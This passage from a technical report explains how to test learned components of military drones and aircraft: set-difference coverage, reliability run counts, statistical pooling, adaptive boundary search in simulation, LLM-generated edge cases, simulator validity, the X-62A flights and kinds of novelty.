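Coverage compares the tests with everything the envelope allows. Testers of a learned component also want to compare its training data with the conditions it will meet. Set-difference coverage, which Lanus and colleagues proposed in 2021, is the share of level combinations in one data set that are absent from another. For data sets A and B it is

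Sₜ(A, B) = |Aₜ \ Bₜ| / |Aₜ|

where Aₜ \ Bₜ means the combinations that appear in A but not in B. The result is 0 if B contains every combination in A, and 1 if the two have none in common.

Suppose a month of reconnaissance flights includes 300 different pairs of levels, and 45 of them never appear in the recogniser's training pictures. Then S₂(operations, training) is 45/300, or 0.15. Swapping the two sets can change the value. If the training pictures include 340 pairs, 255 of them also appear in the flights and 85 do not, so S₂(training, operations) is 85/340, or 0.25.

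The measure depends only on whether a combination appears, so one picture of a town on a dark night counts as much as ten thousand. The total variation distance in the previous section would reflect that difference because it compares how often each condition occurs.

### Whether the measures predict errors

Cody and colleagues tested the idea on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. They trained a network on 9,000 of the images, then rotated all 10,000 by between 15 and 90 degrees and had the network identify the digits. They described each image by four factors: its digit, whether they classed its shape as closed, how dense the ink was, and which of 25 regions it fell in on a map. They built the map by using a second network to compress each image into a short code and placing images with similar codes close together.

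The table gives their results in percentages. An image counts as covered if all its pairs of levels also occur in the upright images.

| Rotation | Images read correctly | Training pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from training images | Correct, covered images | Correct, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 15° | 95 | 4 | 7 | 96 | 81 |
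| 30° | 75 | 6 | 5 | 76 | 51 |
| 45° | 44 | 9 | 10 | 49 | 18 |
| 60° | 27 | 15 | 7 | 31 | 10 |
| 75° | 20 | 25 | 7 | 24 | 9 |
| 90° | 17 | 28 | 9 | 21 | 9 |

The share of training pairs missing from the rotated images rises at every step as accuracy falls. The share of rotated pairs missing from training, calculated in the same direction as the 0.15 above, stays between 5 and 10 per cent while accuracy drops from 95 to 17 per cent. This second measure would have given testers almost no warning here, although most would calculate it first because it shows what the recogniser has never seen.

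Even the first correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any measure that grows with the rotation angle, including the angle itself, would have correlated with the errors. The correlation also disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the map of regions, which they had added because their other factors hardly changed when an image was rotated. They knew in advance that the images would be rotated, but testers preparing for a war do not know which change to build a factor for.

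Coverage did better at picking out hard images. At every angle, the network classified uncovered images much less accurately than covered ones, so a tester with little time could examine the uncovered images first. But at 45 degrees the network still misclassified about half of the covered images, and because there were so many of them, they accounted for roughly three-quarters of its errors.

In a second experiment, Cody and colleagues compared a network trained only on images turned by 15 degrees with one trained on images at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. They tested both at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The second network left 232 test images uncovered, against 1,337 for the first, and correctly classified 85 per cent of its covered images, against 75 per cent. The share of test pairs missing from training fell only from 7.8 to 7.0 per cent, so counting pairs would have hidden most of the improvement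 in image coverage. The comparison also favours the second network because it had more training images, including some at 30 degrees, one of the test angles.

Cody and colleagues tried to fill the gaps directly by retraining the network trained on upright digits only on uncovered images at 60, 75 or 90 degrees, but its accuracy at those angles did not improve. They suggest that these images may be odd cases from which a network learns little about ordinary ones. A developer who learns that 45 pairs are missing should therefore collect images from the whole surrounding region, including plenty of ordinary ones.

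Cody and colleagues present their results as a refutation of Li and colleagues, who had found no correlation between coverage and errors. But both findings could be right, because Li and colleagues measured which internal parts of a network became active, whereas Cody and colleagues measured features of the data.

Cody and Freeman extended the evidence to six public data sets, on subjects such as wine, rice, yeast and breast cancer. They trained three kinds of classifier on each, separated the test items that the classifier got right from those it got wrong, and calculated what share of the combinations in the training data was missing from each group. The two groups differed in nearly every case, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the data set. The researchers then replaced the original features with ones that a program had learned in order to separate the classes. This increased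 the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no significant change in 5 and reduced it in 3.

The differences may also arise from group size, because a small group of items contains fewer combinations than a large one. One classifier got 92 per cent of the cancer cases right, which leaves about 9 wrong answers in a test of 114, and 9 items will lack a great many combinations whatever caused the errors. Cody and Freeman found that the difference grew as classifiers became more accurate, which is what unequal group sizes would produce. An analyst could check this by comparing the wrong answers with equally small random samples of right ones. Cody and Freeman also used all the data, including the test items, to learn the new features.

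Katragadda and colleagues used coverage differently, to choose which examples people should label for training. Their best method combined coverage with the model's uncertainty and came first in six trials, while an established method that ignores coverage came first in seven. Coverage can therefore help to choose data, but none of these experiments used military imagery or involved an enemy, and none gives a number below which a recogniser is safe.

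### How many runs a reliability claim needs

A combination counts as covered once it appears in a run, whether or not the aircraft succeeds. If an aircraft crashed on all 24 flights of a covering array, the tests would still have achieved complete coverage of pairs. Estimating reliability, the probability of success under stated conditions, requires repeated runs.

The simplest calculation assumes that no run fails. If the aircraft fails with probability p each time, and the runs are independent, the chance that it passes n runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent need so many runs that an aircraft with a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

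0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 per cent, testers need 299 runs without a failure, or 473 runs if one fails. Showing that the rate is below 10 per cent takes only 29 runs without a failure. A single successful run shows only that the rate is below 95 per cent, so a covering array that includes a combination once supports no stronger claim about that combination.

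Making the 1 per cent claim separately for every full combination would take 65,536 × 299, or about 19.6 million runs. At four flights a day, one aircraft would need more than 13,000 years.

Simulation makes large numbers of runs practical, but the runs have to be independent. If a simulator gives the recogniser the same picture 299 times, the recogniser will usually return the same answer 299 times, and the testers will learn no more than they would from one run. They have to vary the conditions that the combination doesn't specify, such as the shape of the hedge, the angle of approach and the age of the tracks in the mud. Range tests have a similar problem if all 299 flights are over the same three tanks in the same week.

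Testers can also spread the 299 runs across the envelope by drawing a full combination at random for each run. If they see no failures, they can claim an average failure rate below 1 per cent over that mix. The runs would also be likely to expose a serious weakness that appears when a few particular levels coincide. Suppose the aircraft always fails when three particular levels coincide. If every combination is equally likely, those three levels coincide in one run in 64 on average, and the chance of missing the weakness in all 299 runs is (63/64)²⁹⁹, or about 0.9 per cent. If the weakness needs four levels to coincide, the chance of missing it is 31 per cent.

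With 40 flights, testers have to choose between covering many conditions and repeating a few. The guidebook favours covering many, since repeating a condition shows how much the results vary there but not how the system performs elsewhere. This makes sense while testers are still looking for faults. Once they have found a condition that is difficult for the aircraft and important to commanders, they should repeat it.

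### Pooling runs across conditions

Statistical models can avoid the need for 19.6 million runs by letting each run count as evidence about several conditions. Logistic regression, a common choice, estimates the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In its simplest form, it assumes that each level multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the other levels are. For the aircraft, this means estimating 25 numbers, one for a baseline and one for each of the other 24 levels, instead of 65,536 separate success rates.

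Suppose the aircraft succeeds 95 per cent of the time by day in clear air, giving odds of 19 to 1. Darkness alone reduces its success rate to 80 per cent, or 4 to 1, and haze alone to 90 per cent, or 9 to 1. The model multiplies the original odds by 4/19 for darkness and by 9/19 for haze. It therefore predicts odds of 36 to 19, or a success rate of about 65 per cent, for a dark, hazy night without needing test flights in those combined conditions.

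The prediction may be badly wrong. Haze may be harmless by day, when the daylight camera compensates for the thermal one, but crippling at night, when the aircraft has only the thermal camera. Statisticians can model such interactions by adding a term for each pair of levels, but that raises the number of unknowns from 25 to 277, far more than 40 flights can estimate. A covering array will include at least one flight on a dark, hazy night, but this has only a small chance of contradicting the model. Even two failures in those conditions would not be enough to reject the prediction of 65 per cent, because an aircraft with that success rate would fail twice in a row about 12 per cent of the time.

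Pooling therefore replaces missing runs with an assumption about how performance changes from one condition to the next. Aircraft testers rely on a version of this assumption when they interpolate, but no theory justifies it for a learned component. Analysts can test it only where they have data, by holding back some runs and checking whether the model predicts them, but they most want to use it in conditions where they have no runs.

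American rules require testers to use scientific methods of test design and analysis, and the guidebook explains what this means for autonomous systems. Testers can plan each run to give as much information as possible, and use early results to choose later runs. They can also fit a surrogate model, a simple statistical imitation of a slow simulation, to make quick predictions. The Department of Defense warns them to check such models for overfitting, which happens when a model matches the runs it was built from but predicts new ones poorly. It also tells them to compare both the average and the spread of the model's results with those of live tests.

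The guidebook also recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier knowledge with new results. Suppose a simulation suggests that the aircraft succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and it then succeeds in 6 of 10 live flights. If analysts treat the simulation as worth 20 flights, with 18 successes, their estimate is 24/30, or 80 per cent. If they trust it less and treat it as worth 5 flights, the estimate is 10.5/15, or 70 per cent. Readers who see only the 80 per cent figure can't tell how much it depends on the analysts' trust in the simulator, so analysts should show how the estimate changes with the weight given to the simulation.

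### What a coverage score leaves out

A coverage score only accounts for the factors that someone listed. If all 24 flights take place in summer and snow is not in the table, the aircraft can have complete coverage of pairs without any evidence about snow, and its score will stay the same when winter comes. The digit experiment showed the same problem on a small scale, where the measure was no longer related to errors once the one factor that responded to rotation was gone. Asking mechanics, pilots and intelligence officers what else might matter will add factors to the list, but it will still be incomplete.

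Levels also hide what varies within them. "Visibility of 2–5 km" counts as covered after one flight at 4.8 km, even if the aircraft fails at 3 km. "Camouflage nets" includes both dry and wet nets, which look quite different to a thermal camera. Finer levels help, but they add combinations to test. Eight levels for each factor would give 1,792 pairs, which would take at least 64 runs to cover, and nearly 17 million full combinations. The guidebook lists both overly fine and overly coarse levels as difficulties. Testers can use fewer runs by keeping the coarser levels, choosing a random value within the level for each run and recording it. Analysts can then look for trouble at 3 km even if nobody planned to test for it.

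An enemy may deliberately create the conditions in which a system fails. Suppose the aircraft succeeds 95 per cent of the time, except when it has only its thermal camera and the vehicles are under nets. In that case it succeeds 20 per cent of the time. That pair of conditions makes up one-sixteenth of all combinations, so with equal weights the average success rate is still about 90 per cent. An enemy who has found the weakness will spread nets and dazzle the daylight camera with a laser, and the aircraft will then succeed only one time in five. Random runs without failures support a claim about average performance over conditions that occur naturally or that the testers chose, but not about performance against an enemy who is looking for weaknesses.

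Testers can report the worst results beside the average, but with only one or two runs for each pair of conditions, some pairs will look bad by chance. In a 24-run array, two failed flights could leave dozens of pairs with no recorded success. A poor result for a pair is therefore a reason to fly those conditions again. A better way to find the conditions an enemy would choose is to have a program search for failures in simulation, using the result of each run to choose the next.

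### What the American manual requires

The manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems requires test agencies to define criteria for an adequate operational test, taking into account how much these systems depend on data. It gives two example measures but sets no threshold for either. One is the diversity of the test data, meaning how similar or dissimilar they are to the training data. The manual does not specify whether similar or dissimilar data are better, so an agency needs a reason for the mixture it chooses.

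The other example compares the combinations of features present in or absent from a data set with those in the operational environment. This is close to set-difference coverage, but the manual leaves the agency to choose the factors, their levels and the number of factors in each combination. The digit experiment suggests calculating the difference in both directions, though before a war the operational combinations can only be forecast.

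Elsewhere, the Department of Defense lists combinatorial testing among the advanced methods that operational tests should use. Its glossary defines this as a technique that aims to test all possible interactions of a system's inputs. Read literally, that would mean testing all 65,536 combinations for the notional aircraft, so in practice someone has to decide where to stop. Test plans must also describe how well the data cover the expected operational conditions. Agencies must explain how the system performs throughout the operational space, and they will usually rely on a statistical model to do so. Readers should look for the assumptions the model uses to estimate performance in untested conditions.

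None of these measures requires access to the recogniser's internals. Cody and colleagues see this as an advantage for governments, which often buy a model without full rights to it. But testers need to know the conditions in which each training picture was taken. The manual obliges programme managers to give test agencies the training data and its metadata, which could include the time, place and weather. If the developer bought a million pictures of lorries from the internet, that information may never have been recorded, in which case someone will have to judge the visibility in each picture by eye.

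## Searching simulations for the conditions where a system fails

Testers can run a drone through thousands of simulated scenarios overnight. If they spread those runs evenly across the possible conditions, many will produce results the testers could have predicted. A program can instead use the results so far to choose the next runs and close in on the conditions where the system starts to fail.

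### Performance boundaries

A performance boundary is where a small change in conditions causes a large change in the outcome. In an example from Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley's *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2019), a simulated vehicle has to reach a waypoint without hitting anything or running out of fuel. Moving one obstacle by 0.01 on the map's scale determines whether the vehicle collides. If it avoids the collision, it estimates that it has too little fuel for the way round and turns back. Field tests are expensive, so Mullins and colleagues see no point in running them where the outcome is already certain.

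Suppose the notional reconnaissance aircraft finds tanks whenever visibility is above some threshold between 1 and 10 kilometres. Ten evenly spaced runs locate the threshold to within 1 kilometre. If testers instead run the two extremes first, then set each new run halfway between the highest visibility at which the aircraft has failed and the lowest at which it has succeeded, ten runs locate the threshold to within 9 ÷ 2⁸ kilometres, or about 35 metres.

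Halving works only if there is a single boundary. If the aircraft succeeds at 1 kilometre and at 10 but fails at 3, testers who start with 1 and 10 will see two successes, have no reason to halve the interval, and miss the failure between them. A practical search therefore has to keep testing new conditions as well as refining the boundaries it has found. It also has to handle many parameters at once, which makes the boundary a surface instead of a point.

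Designers set the edge of the operational envelope, but the performance boundary depends on how the system behaves. If testers find a performance boundary well inside the envelope, the designers have to improve the system or shrink the envelope.

### The adaptive loop

An adaptive search usually works like this:

1. Testers choose the parameters to vary, the range of each one and the scores, such as "found the tanks" and "landed safely".
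2. The program runs a first batch of scenarios spread evenly over those ranges.
3. It fits a surrogate model to the results. The model predicts the score of any untried scenario and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
4. It rates many untried scenarios, giving high ratings where the prediction is uncertain or changes steeply and where no earlier run is close.
5. It runs the scenarios with the highest ratings, adds their results to the model and returns to step 4 until the time runs out.
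6. It pairs up neighbouring runs that ended differently. A boundary lies somewhere between the two runs in each pair.

The rating in step 4 balances refinement against exploration. In a simplified version, with invented numbers, the rating of an untried scenario is

r = (v + 0.02) × d

where d is the distance to the nearest completed run, on a scale that gives every parameter a range of 1, and v is the variance of the results nearby. If three of the five nearest runs succeeded and two failed, v is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. At a distance of 0.1, the scenario's rating is 0.026. A scenario in an unexplored corner, at a distance of 0.5 and with five successes as its nearest runs, gets only 0.010, so the program works on the suspected boundary first. Once it has filled in that area, the next scenario there may be only 0.03 from a completed run. Its rating falls to about 0.008, and the program moves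 on to the corner. Without the constant 0.02, the corner's rating would be zero and the program would never go there.

### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

With support from the Department of Defense, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built a tool of this kind for naval test ranges, called the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT). RAPT recommends scenarios for testing uncrewed underwater vehicles. It treats the vehicle's software as a black box, so testers do not need access to the code.

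*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of this search. Its surrogate model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates both a value and its uncertainty at every point. The simulated vehicle had to cross a 2-kilometre area to a goal and return to a recovery point before its battery ran out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, could move east or north, which gave the search six parameters. The researchers chose simple navigation software so that there would be boundaries to find.

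On mathematical functions with known boundaries, the tool's search covered nearly all of a boundary in under half the runs that Latin hypercube sampling needed. The comparison used these functions because the true boundaries of the simulated vehicle were unknown. Latin hypercube sampling spreads its random points evenly along every axis, which makes it a stronger baseline than purely random sampling.

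Gaussian processes become very slow with large amounts of data. In Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral dissertation, a faster method looks for places where neighbouring results disagree and earlier runs are far away. Mullins compared it with a Sobol sequence, a standard way of filling a space evenly. These are the results on a test function with three parameters:

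| Method | Share of the first 3,000 runs that fell near a boundary | Runs needed to cover 90% of the boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol sequence | 3.5% | 26,200 |
| Gaussian process search | 7.4% | 21,300 |
| Neighbour-based search | 12.2% | 12,100 |

Irrelevant parameters can eliminate this advantage. When Mullins added inputs that had no effect on the result, the share of runs near a boundary fell by about 90 per cent, and the search did no better than the Sobol sequence. He then had the program estimate how much each parameter mattered and give less weight to the unimportant ones, which reduced the loss to about 15 per cent. Testers who add every condition they can think of therefore need a similar correction.

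The most realistic trial had 18 parameters, which Mullins chose with advice from test engineers at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center's Keyport division. The vehicle had to visit three areas in order of priority, surface in a set place and time window to transmit, avoid obstacles and a no-go area, and return home. Mullins submitted a million simulated missions for each method. The adaptive search collected at least 50 per cent more examples of the rarer kinds of boundary, but its runs were only about 10 per cent closer to a boundary on average, a smaller improvement than on the test function. Mullins could not measure what share of the boundaries either method had found, because nobody knew where they all were.

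In two scenarios found by such a search, the vehicle tried to get past a barrier, failed and left to transmit. In the first, a shorter transmission window made it give up on the barrier sooner, which saved enough fuel to visit every area. It then became trapped between the barriers and the no-go area, and as its fuel ran down, its safety rules sent it home through the no-go area. In the second, it stayed safe but did not finish the mission. Few people writing scenarios by hand would expect the length of a transmission window to affect whether a vehicle enters a no-go area.

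### When the same scenario has different results

The 2017 version assumed that a scenario would always end the same way. Real vehicles drift and currents vary, so Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley added both to the simulation, generated 40,000 scenarios and ran each ten times. In three runs of one scenario, the vehicle completed the mission safely once, stayed safe without completing it once, and completed it but broke a safety rule once.

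Random variation turns a sharp boundary into a wide band. On a test function, the adaptive search still outperformed evenly spread sampling while the band was narrow. Once the band was so wide that outcomes overlapped everywhere, the program spread its runs evenly, which is reasonable when there is no pattern to follow. Errors scattered at random across the whole space were harder to handle, because each one looked like a new boundary. In Mullins's trials, the search lost much of its advantage as the rate of such errors rose to 10 per cent, though it still outperformed the Sobol sequence. A learned recogniser that occasionally misses a tank for no visible reason could cause the same problem.

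Mullins and colleagues dealt with drift by recording distances instead of passes and failures. When the simulated navigation became so poor that the vehicle kept missing its target, the pass-or-fail boundaries disappeared, but the boundaries based on the vehicle's distance from the waypoint and the recovery point did not move. The vehicle was still making the same decisions but carrying them out badly. An engineer who saw only failed missions might have rewritten the decision software even though the fault was in the navigation.

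### Searching for the most likely failure

RAPT varies the conditions that testers set before a run. Adaptive stress testing varies what happens during the run, such as gusts and sensor errors, and looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. Moss, whose Stanford thesis builds on the method, credits Ritchie Lee of NASA's Ames Research Center with developing it. If aₜ is the disturbance at step t and p(aₜ) its probability, the search looks for the failing sequence with the largest value of

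Σ log p(aₜ)

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the disturbances are independent, the search picks out the most probable route to failure. Suppose a single gust with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would bring down the notional aircraft. Three moderate sensor errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 30, would also bring it down. The three errors together have a probability of 1 in 27,000, so the search should report them first. A boundary search could find both failures but would not rank them by probability.

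The ranking is only as good as the probabilities, and engineers have no reliable ones for an enemy's choices. If testers give well-timed jamming a low probability because it is rare in peacetime, the search will pass over the attack a capable enemy would choose. Testers could instead let the simulated enemy act freely and assign probabilities only to weather and sensor errors.

*ScenePilot* (2026), a study of automated driving, limits hostile behaviour to what is physically possible. A learned program steers the other vehicles towards situations that are feasible but beyond the ability of the driving software. This rules out impossible collisions, from which an engineer would learn nothing. Limiting behaviour to what is possible might suit a military test better than limiting it to what is likely, provided that the limits are those of the enemy's real equipment, such as a jammer's maximum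 power or a tank's top speed.

Hostile scenarios can also change how two systems compare. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), another civil driving study, tested two planning programs in 25 selected scenarios against generated vehicles that cut in and braked. The program that did better in ordinary conditions lost more performance under attack. A result from so few scenarios is weak evidence about planning programs in general, but it is a good reason to compare versions under attack before choosing one.

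### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation randomly varies details of a simulator, such as lighting, surface textures, friction and sensor noise. Developers mostly use it in training, hoping that a system that can handle thousands of slightly inaccurate simulations will also handle the real world. Automatic domain randomisation widens the ranges of these variations as the system improves. The Department of Defense lists it, along with automated boundary testing, among its methods for planning tests of autonomous systems.

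Varying a simulation's settings without steering towards failures is a less efficient way to find them than a search, but it can help testers judge a failure that a search has already found. Suppose the notional aircraft misses three tanks under nets in simulation. Testers could repeat the run 200 times with slightly different net temperatures, camera noise and haze, within the range engineers consider plausible. If the aircraft misses the tanks in 180 of those runs, the failure doesn't depend on one doubtful setting. If it misses them in only 4, the testers may have found a quirk of the simulator.

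If the developer trained the system in simulations with randomised parameters, testers should use different parameter ranges or, better, a different simulator, for the same reason that they need test data independent of the training data.

### Scenarios written by language models

The searches described so far can only vary parameters that somebody has defined. A language model can write new situations, and several researchers tried to use this ability in 2026.

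Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, run such a system on a laptop. They give a language model the requirements and descriptions of the system being tested and its surroundings. The model writes a scenario in a structured text format, including the positions of items such as obstacles, waypoints and goals. A second, independent model criticises the draft, and the first revises it. The program then runs the scenario in simulation and measures the result. If the scenario exposed a weakness, the first model writes similar ones; otherwise it writes a different kind. The researchers then group the scenarios to find which conditions trigger failures.

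Hodge and colleagues report that their method produced more edge cases and exposed hazards at a higher rate than baseline methods in simulation. They designed it around safety standards for civil vehicles. It works without sending data to an outside company, which would suit a military user who has to keep a drone's weaknesses secret.

Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026), in *AutonomyLens*, propose a similar loop for small civil drones. In their example, a drone searching for a missing person in a forested canyon loses track of the person near dense foliage as the wind gusts and satellite navigation degrades. A language model would examine the record, suggest an explanation and write variants with stronger gusts, a different path for the person or an earlier loss of signal. This is an early design without experimental results. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the model may invent explanations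 or settle on one cause when there were several. They therefore want it to cite specific events in the record and state its uncertainty, and they want developers to review everything it proposes.

Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer*, trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on records of a system that manages traffic among civil drones. The transformer chooses which drone to disturb and how, and a separate component blocks actions that break the rules of the domain. They report that over 700 hours of simulation it discovered vulnerabilities more than eight times as efficiently as expert-guided testing. Learning to cause failures was difficult partly because the traffic system corrects most faults by itself, so failures were rare in the records.

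All three of these projects are civil, and none reports a trial on a military system. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) judge that many engineering methods are proven in civil use, but for defence they want researchers to validate them under adversarial and contested conditions. For scenario writing, a sensible trial would give a language model and an experienced opposing-force officer the same aircraft and the same number of simulated runs, and then repeat on a test range the failures that each finds. A model trained on many accounts of past wars may be good at suggesting familiar tricks but poor at inventing new ones.

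### Whether a simulated failure is real

A failure in simulation may come from an error in the simulator. If its builders gave camouflage nets the wrong temperature, a search will produce hundreds of cases in which the aircraft misses tanks under nets. The search is quite likely to turn up such errors because it can't distinguish a weakness in the aircraft from a weakness in the model. Mullins also trained networks to imitate a vehicle's software so that simulations could run faster than real time. This saves many hours, but the networks may also fail where the original software would not.

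Before field tests at Keyport, his team worked to make the simulator match the real vehicle more closely. They measured the vehicle's buoyancy, drag, speed and battery use in Chesapeake Bay. They built new tide models using data from stations near the range for the months when they planned to test, and added realistic drift to the simulated navigation.

The team also chose pairs of scenarios on opposite sides of a boundary, far enough apart that a small error in the simulator would not swap their results. This check is demanding because the simulator has to predict both a success and a failure in nearly the same conditions. The 2017 demonstration covered five boundaries, including one where the vehicle entered a no-go area and one where it abandoned its mission. Mullins reports that the team validated the tests on a real vehicle. The five boundaries are a useful sample of an 18-parameter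 space but leave most of it unchecked.

Even a low-fidelity simulator can be worth searching. Hodge and colleagues cite research in which one exposed bugs in a robot's navigation software. For example, a program that divides by zero when two waypoints coincide will do so however realistic the simulated fog is. Failures of logic and timing found in simulation are therefore more likely to occur in the real system than failures of recognition, which depend on how things look.

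### Whether no failures found means none exist

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a simulator predicts failure in 2 per cent of the conditions in the envelope and success in the other 98. Testers repeat a sample of each on the range. The real aircraft fails in 70 per cent of the conditions where the simulator predicted failure and in 10 per cent of those where it predicted success. Its overall failure rate is

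0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.112,

or about 11 per cent. Nearly nine in ten of those failures occur where the simulator predicted success. Testers who use the range only to confirm simulated failures would conclude that the simulator is fairly good and would never see most of the problem. They should spend some flights on scenarios that the aircraft passed easily in simulation.

A search can also miss failures that the simulator does represent. Suppose a simulation has 18 parameters and the system fails only when each one falls within a particular third of its range. That region takes up 1/3¹⁸ of the space, or about 1 part in 387 million, so a million evenly spread runs would have roughly a 0.3 per cent chance of hitting it. An adaptive search does better only if an early run lands close enough to the region to guide later runs. If the failure depends on just four of the parameters, the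 region takes up 1/81 of the space and any method will find it quickly. A search that finds no failures is therefore fairly good evidence against failures that depend on a few parameters, but very weak evidence against those that depend on many.

According to *Adaptive Stress Testing*, formal verification can prove mathematically that a model contains no violations, but it struggles with large and complex systems. Sampling can't provide that proof, but it can test real software inside a sophisticated simulator. A proof would not solve the problem of the nets either, because it would apply to the model and not to the real aircraft over a real field.

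### The X-62A and the F-16s

The best-known case of learned software moving from simulation to a combat aircraft began in August 2020, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held simulated dogfights. Heron Systems' software beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. The software received exact information about its opponent's position, which no real sensor provides, and it won with close, head-on gun attacks that the Air Force forbids in training because of the risk of collision. The result was valid for the simulation, but it was weak evidence of how the software would perform with imperfect sensors and a reason to avoid collisions.

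In December 2022, software pilots trained by machine learning began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base. DARPA's programme manager reported no major problems in the first flights, but some differences from the simulated results, which he had expected. In September 2023 the aircraft flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board who could take control. DARPA later announced that the safety pilots had not needed to take control during the dogfights. It did not announce who had won, so the public cannot compare the results in flight with the five-to-nil result in simulation.

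According to DARPA, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of about 5,000 lines between flights. Fast revision is a strength in a research programme because the engineers could correct a difference from simulation within days or weeks, but it also means that the 21 flights did not all test the same system. If the software had stayed the same and every flight had succeeded, the flights would support, with 95 per cent confidence, only the claim that fewer than about 13 flights in 100 would fail. Because the software kept changing, they support a weaker claim about the final version.

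The flights showed that learned software could fly a real fighter in close combat practice, which nobody could have shown in a simulator, but they could not show how often or in what conditions it would fail.

The work has since moved to other aircraft, a group of F-16s that the Air Force has fitted with an autonomy kit under a programme called VENOM. Its 96th Test Wing has flown them at Eglin with people supervising the AI. Defense Daily's *USAF F-16 VENOM Aircraft To Enter DARPA’s Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements Program* reports that the Air Force and DARPA have begun another set of tests with one of these aircraft, building on the X-62A flights. DARPA's programme is aimed at beyond-visual-range combat between groups of aircraft, where pilots depend on radar and data links far more than on what they can see. A simulator that predicted a close dogfight well could still be wrong about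 radar and data links, so the engineers will have to check it again for the new task.

With several aircraft and frequent new software versions, most of the evidence about any one version will have to come from simulation. Testers can strengthen that evidence by keeping the boundary pairs from earlier searches and rerunning them after every change. If both runs in a pair now fail, where one used to pass, the change has probably made the software worse under those conditions, and engineers can find out why before the new version flies.

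## Testing for situations the system has never encountered

Scenario writers and search programs can vary only the conditions that somebody has thought to describe. In service, a learned system will also meet novelty, meaning situations it did not encounter in training. Testers can measure how a system copes with some kinds of novelty but can say very little about others.

### Four kinds of novelty

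The notional reconnaissance aircraft might meet any of these:

| Kind of novelty | Example | Inside the operational envelope? |
|---|---|---|
| New combination of familiar conditions | Dirty lenses on a moonlit night over woodland, when training included each condition but never all three | Yes, unless the designers excluded it |
| Familiar factor at an extreme value | Haze thicker than any in the training pictures, which stopped at 3 km visibility | Yes at 1.2 km, no at 800 m |
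| Factor nobody listed | A loose engine mounting that makes the camera shake | Depends on whether the envelope excludes unlisted conditions |
| Situation an enemy creates on purpose | Tanks dressed in canvas and timber to look like farm trailers | Not this one, but other tricks may be |

New combinations of familiar conditions are probably the most common kind of unseen situation. The envelope has 46,800 valid combinations of levels, and few training sets will include them all. Set-difference coverage counts the missing ones. Testers can usually create them because the individual conditions are already available. In this case, they would smear the lenses and wait for a moonlit night.

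Whether a value is extreme depends on the training data as well as the envelope. If the training pictures were all taken in visibility of 3 kilometres or more and the envelope goes down to 1 kilometre, the designers have declared that the aircraft works in thicker haze than its recogniser was trained on. Anyone can find this mistake by comparing the two limits, provided somebody recorded the visibility in the pictures.

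Testers cannot make such a comparison for a factor missing from their list. Suppose the engine mounting loosens after 200 hours in the air. Every aircraft of that age may develop the same shake, and because they all run the same recogniser, they may all miss the same tank, whereas tired pilots will make different mistakes. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warn in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time.

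An enemy's tricks are deliberate, unlike the other novelties, but the situations they create may be the same. The enemy can wait for a rare combination of conditions inside the envelope, jam satellite navigation for longer than the envelope allows, or think of something new. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. Serbian missiles and guns made allied aircraft fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to find, and the Serbs unexpectedly controlled their radar emissions. Flying high and controlling radar emissions were both familiar ideas, but they still upset the plan.

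### The American requirement and its puzzle

A Department of Defense manual requires independent test data for AI-enabled systems to include out-of-distribution samples, so that testers can show that the systems are robust to diverse and changing conditions. The data must also allow for spurious or erroneous inputs and should grow more comprehensive over time. The manual doesn't specify how many samples should be out-of-distribution or how far they should differ from the training data.

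It also describes out-of-distribution samples too loosely, as simply new examples. A photograph of a tank on bare earth in clear daylight may be a new example yet closely resemble thousands of training pictures. A test agency short of time could fill its quota with such photographs. A good average could also hide poor results on a few unfamiliar pictures, so agencies should report results for familiar and unfamiliar pictures separately and describe how the unfamiliar ones differ.

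The requirement is puzzling because testers have to think of a situation before they can include it in a test. How can the resulting data show anything about situations they did not foresee?

A situation can be new to the system being tested even if the tester is familiar with it. For example, a picture of a tank in snow is new to a recogniser trained only on summer pictures, even if the tester who chose it has often seen tanks in snow. The test can show how the recogniser responds to something absent from its training, and the tester's foresight does not invalidate that result.

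What a test measures also depends on what the developers know about it beforehand. If they know the test will include snow, they can add snow to the training data or write a special rule for white backgrounds. The test then measures how well they prepared for snow. If they don't know, it measures how the system copes without that preparation.

No test can include a situation that is new to the testers themselves. Testers can only infer how a system would handle such a situation from how it handles the out-of-distribution samples they did include.

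### Withholding a factor from training

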